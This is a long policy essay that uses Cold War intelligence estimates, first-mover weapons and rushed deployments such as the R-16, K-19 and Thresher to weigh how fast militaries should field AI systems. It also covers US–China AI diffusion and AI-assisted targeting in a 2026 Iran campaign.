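In the August 1960 estimate, published by the State Department as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies acknowledged that they could not positively identify one operational launch site or any training of missile troops. The Army thought this absence was itself important evidence. With help from American contractors, CIA analysts had worked out that a force of 500 missiles might require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of work on that scale. The Air Force believed that American intelligence was missing the evidence. It had a long list of suspected sites,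 but a joint group that examined about 95 possible locations confirmed only the known test range.

Photographs could not settle the argument because U-2s had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended when the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960. The Soviets also tested few ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy took this as a sign that the missile had problems, while the Air Force thought it had none and was already going into service.

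Corona satellites brought back their first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by the following summer their photographs had shown launch sites under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the State Department. The Air Force disagreed and estimated about 50, partly because Soviet foreign policy was so aggressive.

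The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was huge and used a fuel that crews could not store in the missile for long. Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better design. American analysts had seen many tests of the SS-6 and assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely. The analysts also expected about 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe and Asia, but the Soviets built 709.

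### Why the forecasts were too high

In both cases, the agencies had seen a real weapon and knew roughly how many the Soviets could build. They did not know how many the Soviets wanted, so they worked out how many the Soviets would need. Such a forecast can be internally consistent and still be wrong, because a government may dislike the weapon or prefer to spend the money on something else.

Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter report that CIA analysts accepted this as fact in an internal paper four months later. Bluffing made sense for a country that was behind, since it could deter an attack without building the missiles, but it also gave Americans a reason to build more of their own.

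The Air Force, which flew America's bombers and operated its ICBMs, consistently gave the highest figures. The August 1960 estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, and Parkinson and Potter conclude that these footnotes supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Army and Navy had an interest in low figures because they were competing with the Air Force for money, but their figures were closer to the truth. An agency's motive is a good reason to check its claim, but it does not show whether the claim is right.

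Politicians made it harder to lower an estimate. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because intelligence agencies now considered what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. At a hostile Senate hearing a week later, Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the CIA had changed its method. The new method was better, although its estimates were still much too high. However, the change looked like a convenient excuse for an administration under attack over defence.

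The CIA later argued that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. In a 1968 talking paper, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, it partly blamed public comparisons between estimated Soviet programmes and planned American ones, and the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the same comparison. The comparison was unequal because Americans knew their own plans and budgets but were guessing at the Soviet side. People who compare China's stated ambitions for AI with the Pentagon's actual delivery dates make a similar mistake.

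Estimators also thought it safer to guess high. Garthoff writes that they feared an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only mean paying for too much insurance. Suppose, for example, that an analyst thinks a rival has anywhere from 0 to 400 missiles, all equally likely, and that each missile left out of the plan does nine times as much harm as each one wrongly included. Adding a missile to the plan is then worthwhile as long as there is at least a one-in-ten chance that the rival has more than the plan already assumes. The best number to plan for is 360, although the analyst's average guess is 200.

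Planning for 360 is sensible, but reporting 360 as the most likely number is an error. If another office then treats 360 as the middle of a range from 0 to 720 and adds the same safety margin, it will plan for 648. An overestimate also does more than add insurance, because American reactions to a feared Soviet build-up could affect what the Soviets did next. Garthoff points out that the estimators rarely considered this effect.

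### A fast aircraft mistaken for an agile one

Western analysts misjudged the quality of the MiG-25, a Soviet jet they saw in the late 1960s. They knew it had set records for speed and altitude, and many wrongly concluded from its two very powerful engines and large wings that it was also agile enough to beat American fighters in close combat.

In September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected and landed his MiG-25 at Hakodate in Japan. American and Japanese specialists took the aircraft apart before Japan returned it. They found that it was heavy, built largely of steel, and had a powerful radar that used vacuum tubes. It was an interceptor, designed to climb quickly and fly fast in a straight line towards a bomber. It manoeuvred poorly, and flying at top speed could ruin its engines.

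The analysts had correctly estimated the aircraft's speed but were wrong to infer its other capabilities. Someone who sees a Chinese AI model score well on a public test could make the same mistake by assuming that a drone using it will work in smoke, under jamming or with a tired operator. Analysts could at least get some clues from the aircraft's outline, but a photograph of a drone does not show which objects its software misidentifies.

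### Forecasts that were too low

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA had considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one, and it repeated both dates in a memorandum three weeks after the explosion. By then, an American aircraft over the Pacific had collected radioactive debris from the test. The agencies soon began to overestimate the Soviet program instead. Garthoff reports that a CIA memorandum of August 1950 credited the Soviets with 25 usable bombs, when they had no stockpile of ready weapons.

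In articles published in 1974, the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the idea that the United States always exaggerated Soviet strength. He argued that American officials had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy in the years after the missile gap. Garthoff disagrees with many of those who worried about Soviet strength in the 1970s, but his figures for ICBM launchers support Wohlstetter on this point.

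| Year of estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Every actual number was above the top of the range. Even the Air Force's 1964 forecast of 600 to 900 was too low. The agencies had assumed that the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack and would not try to match the United States. They had also misjudged what Soviet leaders wanted in the 1950s, but in the opposite direction.

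Satellites had made American analysts much better at counting Soviet missiles already in place, but couldn't show how many more the Soviet Union had decided to build. An estimate published by the State Department put the number of launchers in mid-1964 at 205 to 235, and Garthoff gives the actual number as 209. The same estimate projected 250 to 350 for mid-1965, when the actual number was still 209.

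The low forecasts helped cause the next exaggeration. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, write a rival estimate. The panel expected the Soviets to have 500 of their new Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It also had no evidence that the Soviets had a new method of finding submarines, and it treated that lack of evidence as a reason for concern. This reasoning is hard to refute because a search that finds nothing can only increase the suspicion.

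The Pentagon's 2020 forecast of China's nuclear build-up is a recent example of a forecast that was too low. Its report on the Chinese military that year estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads and would at least double that number within ten years. Its 2022 report already put the number above 400. Anyone who had expected a slow expansion was mistaken, although the words "at least" allowed for faster growth and China may have changed its plans. In 2021, commercial satellite photographs of new missile silos helped to reveal the faster expansion.

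### What this record permits

No single correction would have fixed these forecasts, because some were too high and others too low. The main forecast of February 1960 was about four times too high for mid-1963. The 1964 estimate was 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970, when the Soviets had 1,371, so dividing it by four to correct for the earlier error would have made it less accurate. These cases are famous because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often intelligence agencies are wrong in general.

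Past estimates of rivals' weapons show which claims deserve more trust. American agencies became good at counting large objects that already existed but remained poor at predicting what a rival would choose to build, and analysts misjudged how well the MiG-25 worked. The claim that China will field military AI early and test it lightly is both a prediction about Chinese choices and a judgement about quality. It may be true, since forecasts of a rival's speed were sometimes too cautious. But an official who is certain of it is relying on a kind of judgement that American agencies have often got wrong, and on thinner public evidence than they had for Soviet missiles.

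The history also weakens the opposite claim, that fears about China are just another missile gap. Someone who dismissed fears about Soviet ICBMs this way in 1964 would have been badly wrong. A policy based on such forecasts should therefore work tolerably well whether China moves faster or slower than expected. More test ranges and test staff would be useful in both cases. Cancelling tests would be harder to defend if the forecast proved wrong.

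### What could take the place of satellite photographs

US intelligence agencies judged in 1961 that even a simple Soviet missile complex, with its railway lines, concrete pads and housing, took about two years to build, or perhaps 18 months with practice. By counting the sites already under construction, they could set a rough upper limit on the Soviet force in mid-1963. Military AI has no comparable limit, because the PLA could load a new program onto 1,000 drones in days and the drones would look the same from above.

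Some of the tests are visible, however. Satellites can photograph ranges where the PLA sets out decoys and target vehicles, and radio receivers may pick up signals from drones in flight. Suppose analysts see about 40 trial flights before a new drone enters service, and all of them succeed. If each flight counts as one trial, the analysts could not rule out a failure rate of 7% from the flights alone. That figure is only a rough guide, because the PLA may have flown more than the analysts saw, tested many targets on each flight or run thousands of simulations, but it would still be better evidence of testing than a speech about China's ambitions.

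Engineers could learn about Chinese military AI from a captured or crashed drone, as they learned about the MiG-25 from Belenko's aircraft. If they could extract the drone's program, they could run it on their own pictures and count the mistakes. This would show how well that version works, but not whether it had been carefully tested, because good design alone could produce a good result. The result could also go out of date with the next update, whereas the Soviets could not quickly rebuild every MiG-25. Foreign buyers of Chinese drones might supply longer records, including crashes and faults that the maker had to fix, although export versions may differ from the PLA's own.

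Penkovsky's modern counterpart would be someone with access to PLA test reports, especially those on failed trials.

Analysts could also follow the example of the 1959 panel, which said how many Soviet tests it expected before it knew the result. They could write down in advance how many trials a careful PLA drone programme would need and how long those would take. If they then saw far fewer trials, the PLA might be testing lightly, or the drone might be in trouble, as the SS-6 was. Watching whether the drone still entered service on schedule would help them tell which.

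## Whether fielding first gives a lasting advantage

Even if officials knew exactly when China would field a particular AI system, they would still have to judge how much fielding their own later would disadvantage them. That depends on how long the side that fields first stays ahead and on whether its system works well during that time.

### Counting the useful months

A military's useful lead is the time until a rival fields an equal system or a way to counter it, minus the time the military needs to make its own system dependable. If the United States fields a drone 12 months before China has an equal one, and American engineers need nine months to fix the faults that crews discover, the useful lead is three months.

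Testing first would not necessarily shorten the useful lead. If the engineers spent the same nine months fixing the drone on a test range, it would enter service in month nine, work reliably from the start and have no equal until month 12, so the useful lead would again be three months. Early fielding gives a longer lead only if engineers find faults faster in service than on the range. If testers could find and fix the faults in five months, testing first would give a useful lead of seven months.

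Using the drone in service can lengthen the lead by speeding up repairs. It can also lead to improvements on the original design, so that China needs longer to match it. But an enemy that encounters the drone early, or recovers a wreck, can start developing countermeasures sooner.

| What happens after early fielding | Rival's equal or answer arrives | System is dependable | Useful lead |
|---|---|---|---|
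| Original example | Month 12 | Month 9 | 3 months |
| Use speeds up repairs | Month 12 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| Use speeds up repairs and improves the design | Month 15 | Month 6 | 9 months |
| Enemy studies the drone and finds an answer | Month 8 | Month 9 | None |
| Use speeds up repairs, but the enemy finds an answer | Month 8 | Month 6 | 2 months |

In the last row, the military saves three months of repairs by using the drone but loses four months by revealing it, so it ends up worse off than in the original example. The military can learn some of the same things while revealing less if it holds exercises with ordinary crews, away from the enemy.

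Early fielding has value beyond the useful lead it provides. A drone that works six times in ten may still save lives before its faults are fixed, and trained crews remain valuable after a rival catches up.

### Three weapons that came first

Britain completed HMS Dreadnought in December 1906. The ship carried ten 12-inch guns, and steam turbines made it faster than older battleships. Germany commissioned its first broadly comparable ship, Nassau, in October 1909, so the British lead lasted about 34 months. The lead faded because German industry could already build such a ship once the navy wanted one. Dreadnought also reduced the value of Britain's many older battleships, although waiting might not have protected them, since the United States and Japan were working on similar designs. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, Britain had 28 dreadnoughts to Germany's 16. That advantage came mostly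 from years of building more ships rather than from the 34-month head start.

Tanks first fought on the Somme on 15 September 1916. Britain had 49 available, about 32 reached their starting points, and many of those broke down or got stuck. The rest helped to capture the village of Flers but did not break through the German defences. German-built tanks did not appear in battle until March 1918, 18 months after the British ones, but German armour-piercing bullets were already going through British tanks at Bullecourt in April 1917. The Germans also captured two tanks there to study.

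Britain first used tanks to great effect at the Battle of Cambrai in November 1917, 14 months after fielding them on the Somme. Germany had a countermeasure after seven months, so by this measure the first tanks gave Britain no useful lead. British engineers then thickened the armour, and the improved tank was in battle by June 1917. Winston Churchill, an early supporter of tanks, thought the army had revealed them too soon and in too small numbers. Defenders of the Somme attack can reply that it taught crews and designers things they could not have learned in England, and that within days the British commander asked for 1,000 more tanks.

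The American F-117, an aircraft shaped to reflect very little radar energy back to its source, gave the United States a lasting advantage. The first unit was ready for operations in October 1983. The government kept the aircraft secret until 1988 and first used it in combat in December 1989. In the 1991 Gulf War, F-117s flew about 1,300 missions without a loss. China's J-20, the first stealth fighter in service outside the United States, arrived in 2017, more than 33 years after the F-117. Serbian forces shot down one F-117 in March 1999. Even if the useful lead began only when the aircraft was first tested in combat and ended with that loss, it lasted more than nine years.

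The F-117's lead lasted partly because no civilian market gave other countries a reason to develop stealth. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, calls stealth an outlier that has proved uniquely hard to copy. Secrecy also helped by letting crews fly the aircraft for six years before any enemy faced it. The programme took only about five years to go from development contract to working unit, even though both small prototypes crashed in tests.

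### What a rival can copy

Horowitz argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how far a military must reorganise to use it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals were attached to battleships and at first wanted carrier aircraft mainly to spot for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships. They used carriers as mobile airfields and overtook Britain, even though Britain had fielded the technology first. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate carriers in the same way and failed, so the navies that did reorganise kept their lead over it.

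Horowitz described two possibilities for military AI. If it relies on commercial technology, it will spread quickly and being first will bring little advantage. If it depends on research that only militaries do, such as software to coordinate a whole battle, early adopters could stay ahead for longer. In a separate essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expected AI's wide range of uses to limit first-mover advantages in most areas. He also expected governments to feel pressure to hurry in either case, because a rival's lead is more frightening when copying is slow, and everyone has to move quickly to keep up when copying is fast. An official's sense of urgency is therefore poor evidence that hurrying brings an advantage.

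*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) gives more weight to the difficulty of copying. It contrasts Germany's quick response to Dreadnought with China's long struggle to build fighters as good as American ones. Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons are too complex to copy just by knowing the design. They therefore dispute the older view that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness" because they can use the leaders' research.

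Much of what a copier lacks is experience with faults. In an article for War on the Rocks, the Gillis use an error rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of software, which would mean 5,900 defects in a fighter with a million lines. They see no shortcut to finding and fixing them. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they add that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Showing that the failure rate is no higher than that takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

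The Gillis' argument supports testing, perhaps more than they intended. If the hardest thing to copy is knowledge of what goes wrong and how to fix it, a military that fields a drone before acquiring that knowledge leaves its rival less to catch up with. But Robert Farley objects in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that much important military technology is far easier to master than the Gillis' examples. Cheap attack drones are probably among the easier ones, since the American LUCAS copied an Iranian design and was in combat within a year.

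Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, puts less weight on being first. In his book, as summarised by Wellisz (2024) in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, he argues that countries rise more by spreading technologies such as electricity across their whole economies than by dominating a few leading industries. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply this idea to war and expect such technologies to have broad but delayed military effects.

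Suppose one military starts using an AI planning tool a year before its rival but brings in only 5% of its units each year, while the rival brings in 20%. The rival catches up 16 months after the first military started. At three years, 40% of the rival's units use the tool, compared with 15% of the first military's. In Ding's view, a few months of testing for one system should hardly affect the long-run balance. An approval process that delays every system and every unit would matter much more, which is a fair argument for faster approvals.

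Experts disagree about whether the United States or China spreads technology better. Ding told The Wire China that the United States does. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* describes a Chinese system in which the state steers universities, laboratories and companies towards military needs, and identifies bureaucratic friction as the main American weakness. The Cipher Brief cites a Stanford ranking that puts the United States 24th in AI adoption, at 28%, but that figure is for civilian use, and an army may adopt AI much faster or slower than its country's office workers.

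### A gap of months between models

When DeepSeek released its V4 model, it acknowledged trailing the best American models by three to six months. The research group Epoch AI puts the gap closer to seven months. The Cipher Brief calls such a lead "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces need years to turn a model into an advantage in battle.

The gap between two countries' models does not by itself determine which military fields a capability first. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one after seven months, and American forces take 24 months to connect their model to sensors, train crews and change their plans. If Chinese forces take 18 months to do the same, they have the capability in month 25, a month behind. If they take 12, they are ready in month 19 and lead by five months. If they take 36, they are 19 months behind.

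Models also spread more easily than the data and practice that make them useful in war. A Chinese unit can download an open model in an afternoon, but it would still lack years of American sonar recordings and a staff that has practised with the software. Military data of this kind often cannot be bought, and each side has reason to keep its own secret.

The best models may not be available at the front. OpenAI's models reach the Pentagon only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so nobody can build them into a drone that must keep working after the enemy cuts its connection. Such a drone needs a smaller program, so comparing the two countries' best chatbots is a poor way to predict whose drones would find more tanks.

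### What crews learn from using a system

The strongest argument for speed is that use produces data and trained operators that no test range can supply, because a range cannot recreate a real enemy's habits or weeks of fatigue. The January AI strategy lists "combat-proven operational data" among America's advantages, according to FPRI, and a military that waits for its rival to fight first gives up that advantage. More than 100,000 people now use the Maven targeting and command system (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and China could copy the software without acquiring their experience.

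The war with Iran provides good examples. In *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, says that necessity drove the service to use available machine-learning tools in combat. He credits AI with cutting the time it takes to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. His claim about saved aircraft is hard to check from outside, but it is easy to see how a quicker warning would help. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, also learned from the war that the department needed a better view of its munitions stocks, a need that a test of target recognition would not have revealed.

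The advantage of starting to learn earlier may shrink each year, though. Suppose a system fails 40% of the time when it enters service, and each year of use halves that rate. If China fields a similar system a year after the United States, the American system stays a year ahead, but its failure rate is 20 percentage points lower after its first year, ten points lower after its second and five points lower after its third.

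Using a system also teaches a military little unless someone checks the results, and missed targets rarely leave a record. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that a military that does not assess the effects of AI-assisted operations can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

Maven's history suggests that long use doesn't ensure accuracy. American forces introduced it in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). More than six years later, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published showed that it still identified objects correctly only about 60% of the time. Shabibi, writing for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. But the Pentagon has not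 disclosed which strikes relied on Maven, and President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, so Shabibi could not isolate Maven's effect.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The campaign that began on 28 February 2026 was the first large war in which American forces used Maven together with Anthropic's Claude model, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the *Washington Post*. The software proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven had been in service for more than eight years by then, although the language model was a recent addition, so the campaign is not necessarily a test of hurried fielding.

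Plenty of evidence shows that American forces struck quickly in the Iran war. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which Kane and Chaudhry describe as more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a think-tank estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Stanley said in a sworn statement that Maven had enabled forces to use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and he credited Grok, xAI's model. *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reports that he was arguing against a lawsuit that could have disrupted xAI's data centre. He therefore had a reason to stress how much Grok contributed.

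These figures don't separate the effect of AI from the effects of more aircraft, more munitions and weeks of preparation. They also measure output, not accuracy. If 5% of 13,000 targets were mistakes, 650 strikes would have hit the wrong place. A slower campaign with the same error rate and a third as many targets would have made about 217 mistakes. Speed could reduce the error rate if it gave analysts more time to check each target, or raise it if commanders used the time saved to approve more strikes.

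The public has no such error rate for the Iran campaign. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to comment on how the system had performed. The best-known error is the first-day strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's account. He cites media reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, points to outdated data that people had compiled. The Pentagon has not released its findings, and even a full explanation of one strike would not show how often the software was wrong.

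Evidence of military effect is mixed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that it achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by about 90% within a month. But at that point American intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles, according to 444's *Az USA szerint Irán rakétáinak csak harmadát sikerült biztosan megsemmisíteni* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Reuters report. Another third were probably damaged or buried.

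The Bangladeshi newspaper *Prothom Alo*, citing American intelligence assessments, reported that Iranian decoys left American officials unsure how many real launchers they had destroyed, and that Iranian crews dug out some bombed bunkers within hours. Part of the fall in attacks may therefore have come from Iran hiding its launchers. In November the Israeli news site ynet relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its prewar stock. An Israeli official said that Iran was rearming, so some of those missiles may be new, and the figure does not measure what the spring strikes destroyed.

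By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had struck most of the targets on their list, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A slower campaign might have gone worse, though nobody can compare the two. A targeting system can also work as intended in a war that fails to achieve its political aims.

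The campaign provides even less evidence about the value of a lead over China. Iran had no comparable targeting system, so the war did not show what a military gains by fielding one a year before an equal rival. The war also gave Chinese analysts months to study how American forces use their system, which could shorten the time that a lead remains useful.

The Pentagon could still estimate the accuracy of the strikes it has already made by having independent analysts check a random sample of 300 of the 13,000 targets against later pictures and reports. If 5% of the sample were mistakes, the true rate for all 13,000 would probably be within about 2.5 percentage points of that.

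## Cold War weapons rushed into service

Advocates of early fielding accept that some systems will fail, and they expect to fix them while they are in use. American and Soviet officials took the same risk during the Cold War, when each side rushed weapons into service because it feared the other would get ahead. Some of these weapons killed their own crews, and one would often have failed if used in a nuclear war, but others arrived years early and worked.

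### The R-16 missile

The first Soviet intercontinental missile was too unwieldy to deploy in large numbers, so Soviet leaders waited for the R-16, designed by Mikhail Yangel's bureau. Khrushchev was anxious to have it, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the rocket forces, pressed the designers to hurry. Yangel reluctantly agreed to deliver the first missile to the test range in September 1960, with many technical problems unsolved. Aerospaceweb's *Nedelin Disaster* reports that both men hoped for a successful launch before 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

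Crews took the missile to its pad on 21 October and began filling it with toxic, corrosive propellants. Late on 23 October they found a short circuit that had melted the insulation on some wiring and set off a valve in the first-stage engine. The commission in charge of the test decided to replace parts on the fuelled missile rather than take the safer course of draining the tanks and clearing the pad first, according to an account from the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute.

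On 24 October, the second-stage engine started while many people were still working around the missile, and it ignited the fuel below. The explosion killed dozens of people, including Nedelin, as The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* recounts.

The evidence that haste caused these deaths is strong, because officials knew about the fault, had a safer way to repair it and were trying to meet a deadline. Haste didn't save time either, since the anniversary was two weeks away and the next missile did not reach the range until 1 January 1961, ten weeks after the explosion. By then, according to RussianSpaceWeb, engineers were upgrading the flight-control system, which received most of the blame, and a new commission chairman had made individuals strictly responsible for technical work. The R-16 later entered service.

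### The submarine K-19

K-19 was the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles, and the Soviet navy wanted it to counter American missile submarines. A pump failure caused a loss of reactor coolant during trials in December 1960. The navy still commissioned the boat on 30 April 1961.

Nine weeks later, on 4 July, a pipe burst in the cooling system of one of its reactors. According to a declassified account released by the U.S. Department of Defense, the crew had difficulty because an engineering oversight had put the pipe out of reach. Some of the 139 men aboard improvised another cooling system while exposed to intense radiation, and eight of those sailors died within weeks.

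Accounts of the cause differ. Awesome Stories quotes the inquiry's findings, which the captain, Nikolai Zateyev, later read. They blamed workers who had welded near the cooling pipes without covering the surfaces with asbestos cloth, which broke the rules. A spark could have started an invisible crack. War History Online's *The Soviet ‘Hiroshima’ Submarine That Inspired Harrison Ford’s ‘K-19’* reports that a retired rear admiral, Nikolai Mormul, blamed a reactor start-up on shore in which nobody had attached a pressure gauge to the cooling circuit. The American account also mentions reports that a pump broke down.

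Both Soviet explanations involve a missing precaution, and haste is a plausible reason for it. But a careless welder can ruin a pipe even without a deadline, so the link to haste is weaker than for the R-16. The navy accepted the submarine less than five months after an earlier loss of coolant, which is better evidence of haste.

The navy replaced the damaged boat's reactors and returned it to the fleet. Mikhail Gorbachev wrote in 2006 that the government had kept all information about the accident secret until 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev Nominates 1961 Soviet Sub Crew for Nobel Prize* (2006). He also thought other countries could have mistaken a reactor explosion for an attack.

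### The W47 warhead

The Polaris missile, which American submarines carried from 1960, needed an unusually small nuclear warhead, the W47. In *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had designed the warhead, explain what went wrong with it.

A warhead is "one-point safe" if its chemical explosive can go off by accident at any single point without causing a nuclear explosion. Livermore had not made the W47 one-point safe when both superpowers suspended nuclear tests in 1958. Without tests it couldn't develop a safer design, so it added a mechanical safety device that had to complete an arming operation before the warhead would work. Similar devices had worked in other weapons, and the designers were confident in this one.

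The device corroded in storage. When inspectors sampled the warheads, the mechanism in many of them did not finish arming. Miller and colleagues write that "a large fraction" of the W47s would have been duds, and the number was growing as the warheads aged. Nobody was hurt, but a submarine commander ordered to fire could not have known which missiles carried duds.

The United States fired one Polaris missile with a live W47 warhead, in May 1962, and the warhead exploded as intended. This was weak evidence of reliability, since a warhead that failed half the time would have had an even chance of passing a single test. Livermore eventually replaced the W47's primary, the fission bomb that sets off the rest of the warhead, with one known to be one-point safe, and the new design needed its own nuclear test.

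Missing tests clearly led to a worse design, but it is less clear that haste was to blame. A political decision stopped the tests, but the Navy chose to send the missile to sea rather than wait for tests to resume in 1961. Miller and colleagues were arguing against further limits on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to choose alarming examples. *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, a rival Livermore report by the physicist Ray Kidder, concluded that such problems had little or no relevance to the weapons of 1987. His conclusion about later warheads does not imply that the early W47 was sound.

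### USS Thresher

The American submarine Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep-dive test, after nine months of repairs and alterations at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard. The U.S. Navy's *Department of Navy Releases Records Related to Loss of USS Thresher* (2020) lists 129 dead, 112 of them crew and 17 shipyard personnel.

Thresher could dive to about 1,300 feet, compared with 700 feet for other American submarines built since the war. Its seawater pipes had thousands of silver-brazed joints, in which a melted silver alloy seals one pipe to another. Such joints had recently failed on other submarines after passing pressure tests. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, was worried enough to have the joints in the reactor plant welded instead.

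A new ultrasonic test could detect bad joints. The shipyard used it on every joint it worked on but tested only 145 of the more than 3,000 others, to avoid further delays, according to a volunteer research team writing for the U.S. Naval Institute. About 14% of the 145 failed. If the rest were similar, Thresher went to sea with about 400 bad joints.

The yard had already had a warning from the submarine Skipjack, where it tested 109 joints at random and found that 18, or about 17%, had too little bond. In the U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963), Captain John Guerry testified that he did not believe this had made the yard's managers worry about Thresher. He also gave a reason besides haste for the small number of tests on Thresher. Inspectors had to identify and record every joint, and he said they had let the paperwork slow them down.

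It is also uncertain whether the joints sank the submarine. The court thought that Thresher had probably flooded through a hole two to five inches wide, most likely from a failed joint, and that the reactor had then shut down. It reported before anyone had photographed the wreck. The research team now thinks major flooding is unlikely, partly because the escort ship heard the hull collapse but no flooding, though smaller leaks could have made Thresher too heavy (U.S. Naval Institute).

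Another missing test may have mattered more. To surface in an emergency, a submarine uses compressed air to blow water out of its ballast tanks. The Navy had tested this system on Thresher for only a few seconds at shallow depth. After the loss, engineers ran a longer test on a sister ship tied to a pier. Ice formed on strainers in the air pipes and kept blocking the flow. According to one participant's account in a U.S. Naval Institute article, the system delivered about a tenth of the air it was designed to. A test lasting minutes would have revealed the fault before Thresher dived.

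Other evidence counts against haste as the cause of Thresher's loss. According to a U.S. Navy history, the submarine had been in service since August 1961, had survived severe explosive shock tests and had been at or near its maximum depth at least 40 times. Senior officers took those dives as proof that the old joints were sound. The research team mainly blames the Navy's failure to appreciate the danger of nearly doubling the diving depth while keeping many older systems and procedures.

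Competition with the Soviet Union encouraged the Navy to build a submarine like Thresher. An earlier U.S. Naval Institute article gave reasons to think this pressure contributed to the loss, but called for more study. Nobody has shown that a particular Soviet threat led anyone to skip a particular test, so the evidence that military rivalry sank Thresher is weak. The loss is good evidence that a new design can outgrow its old safety standards.

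### The SUBSAFE programme

The Navy responded with the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE, which certifies that a submarine can keep water out and recover if water gets in. Sullivan, Iwanowicz and colleagues describe the aim as "maximum reasonable assurance" in *Naval sea systems command submarine safety (SUBSAFE) program*. A submarine must meet specific requirements when the Navy receives it, and the Navy must maintain the certification throughout the ship's life.

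SUBSAFE covers the hull, the surfaces that steer the submarine, and the systems that carry seawater, hydraulic fluid and high-pressure air. Builders must show that they used the right materials and did the work according to plan. The Navy also installed a new emergency system that sends air to the ballast tanks by a shorter path. The programme deliberately leaves out many other possible faults, according to DVIDS, the military's media service, so a certified submarine could still have a faulty sonar.

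According to 2003 testimony to Congress, published by SpaceRef, the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one submarine at sea, Scorpion in 1968, which it had not certified. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 21 by now.

SUBSAFE probably didn't cause all of that improvement. The old average includes primitive boats from the First World War era, and between 1946 and 1963 the Navy lost only about one submarine every six years. Even at that rate, it would have lost about ten since 1963.

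The Navy does not appear to have published how much time SUBSAFE adds to building or repairing a submarine. The rules took years to settle and went through 37 changes before the Navy issued a full manual in 1974. Meanwhile, the Navy let uncertified submarines go to sea but limited how deep they could dive, so it kept most of their military value. Scorpion sank while under such a limit, and experts still disagree about why.

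### Polaris and Corona

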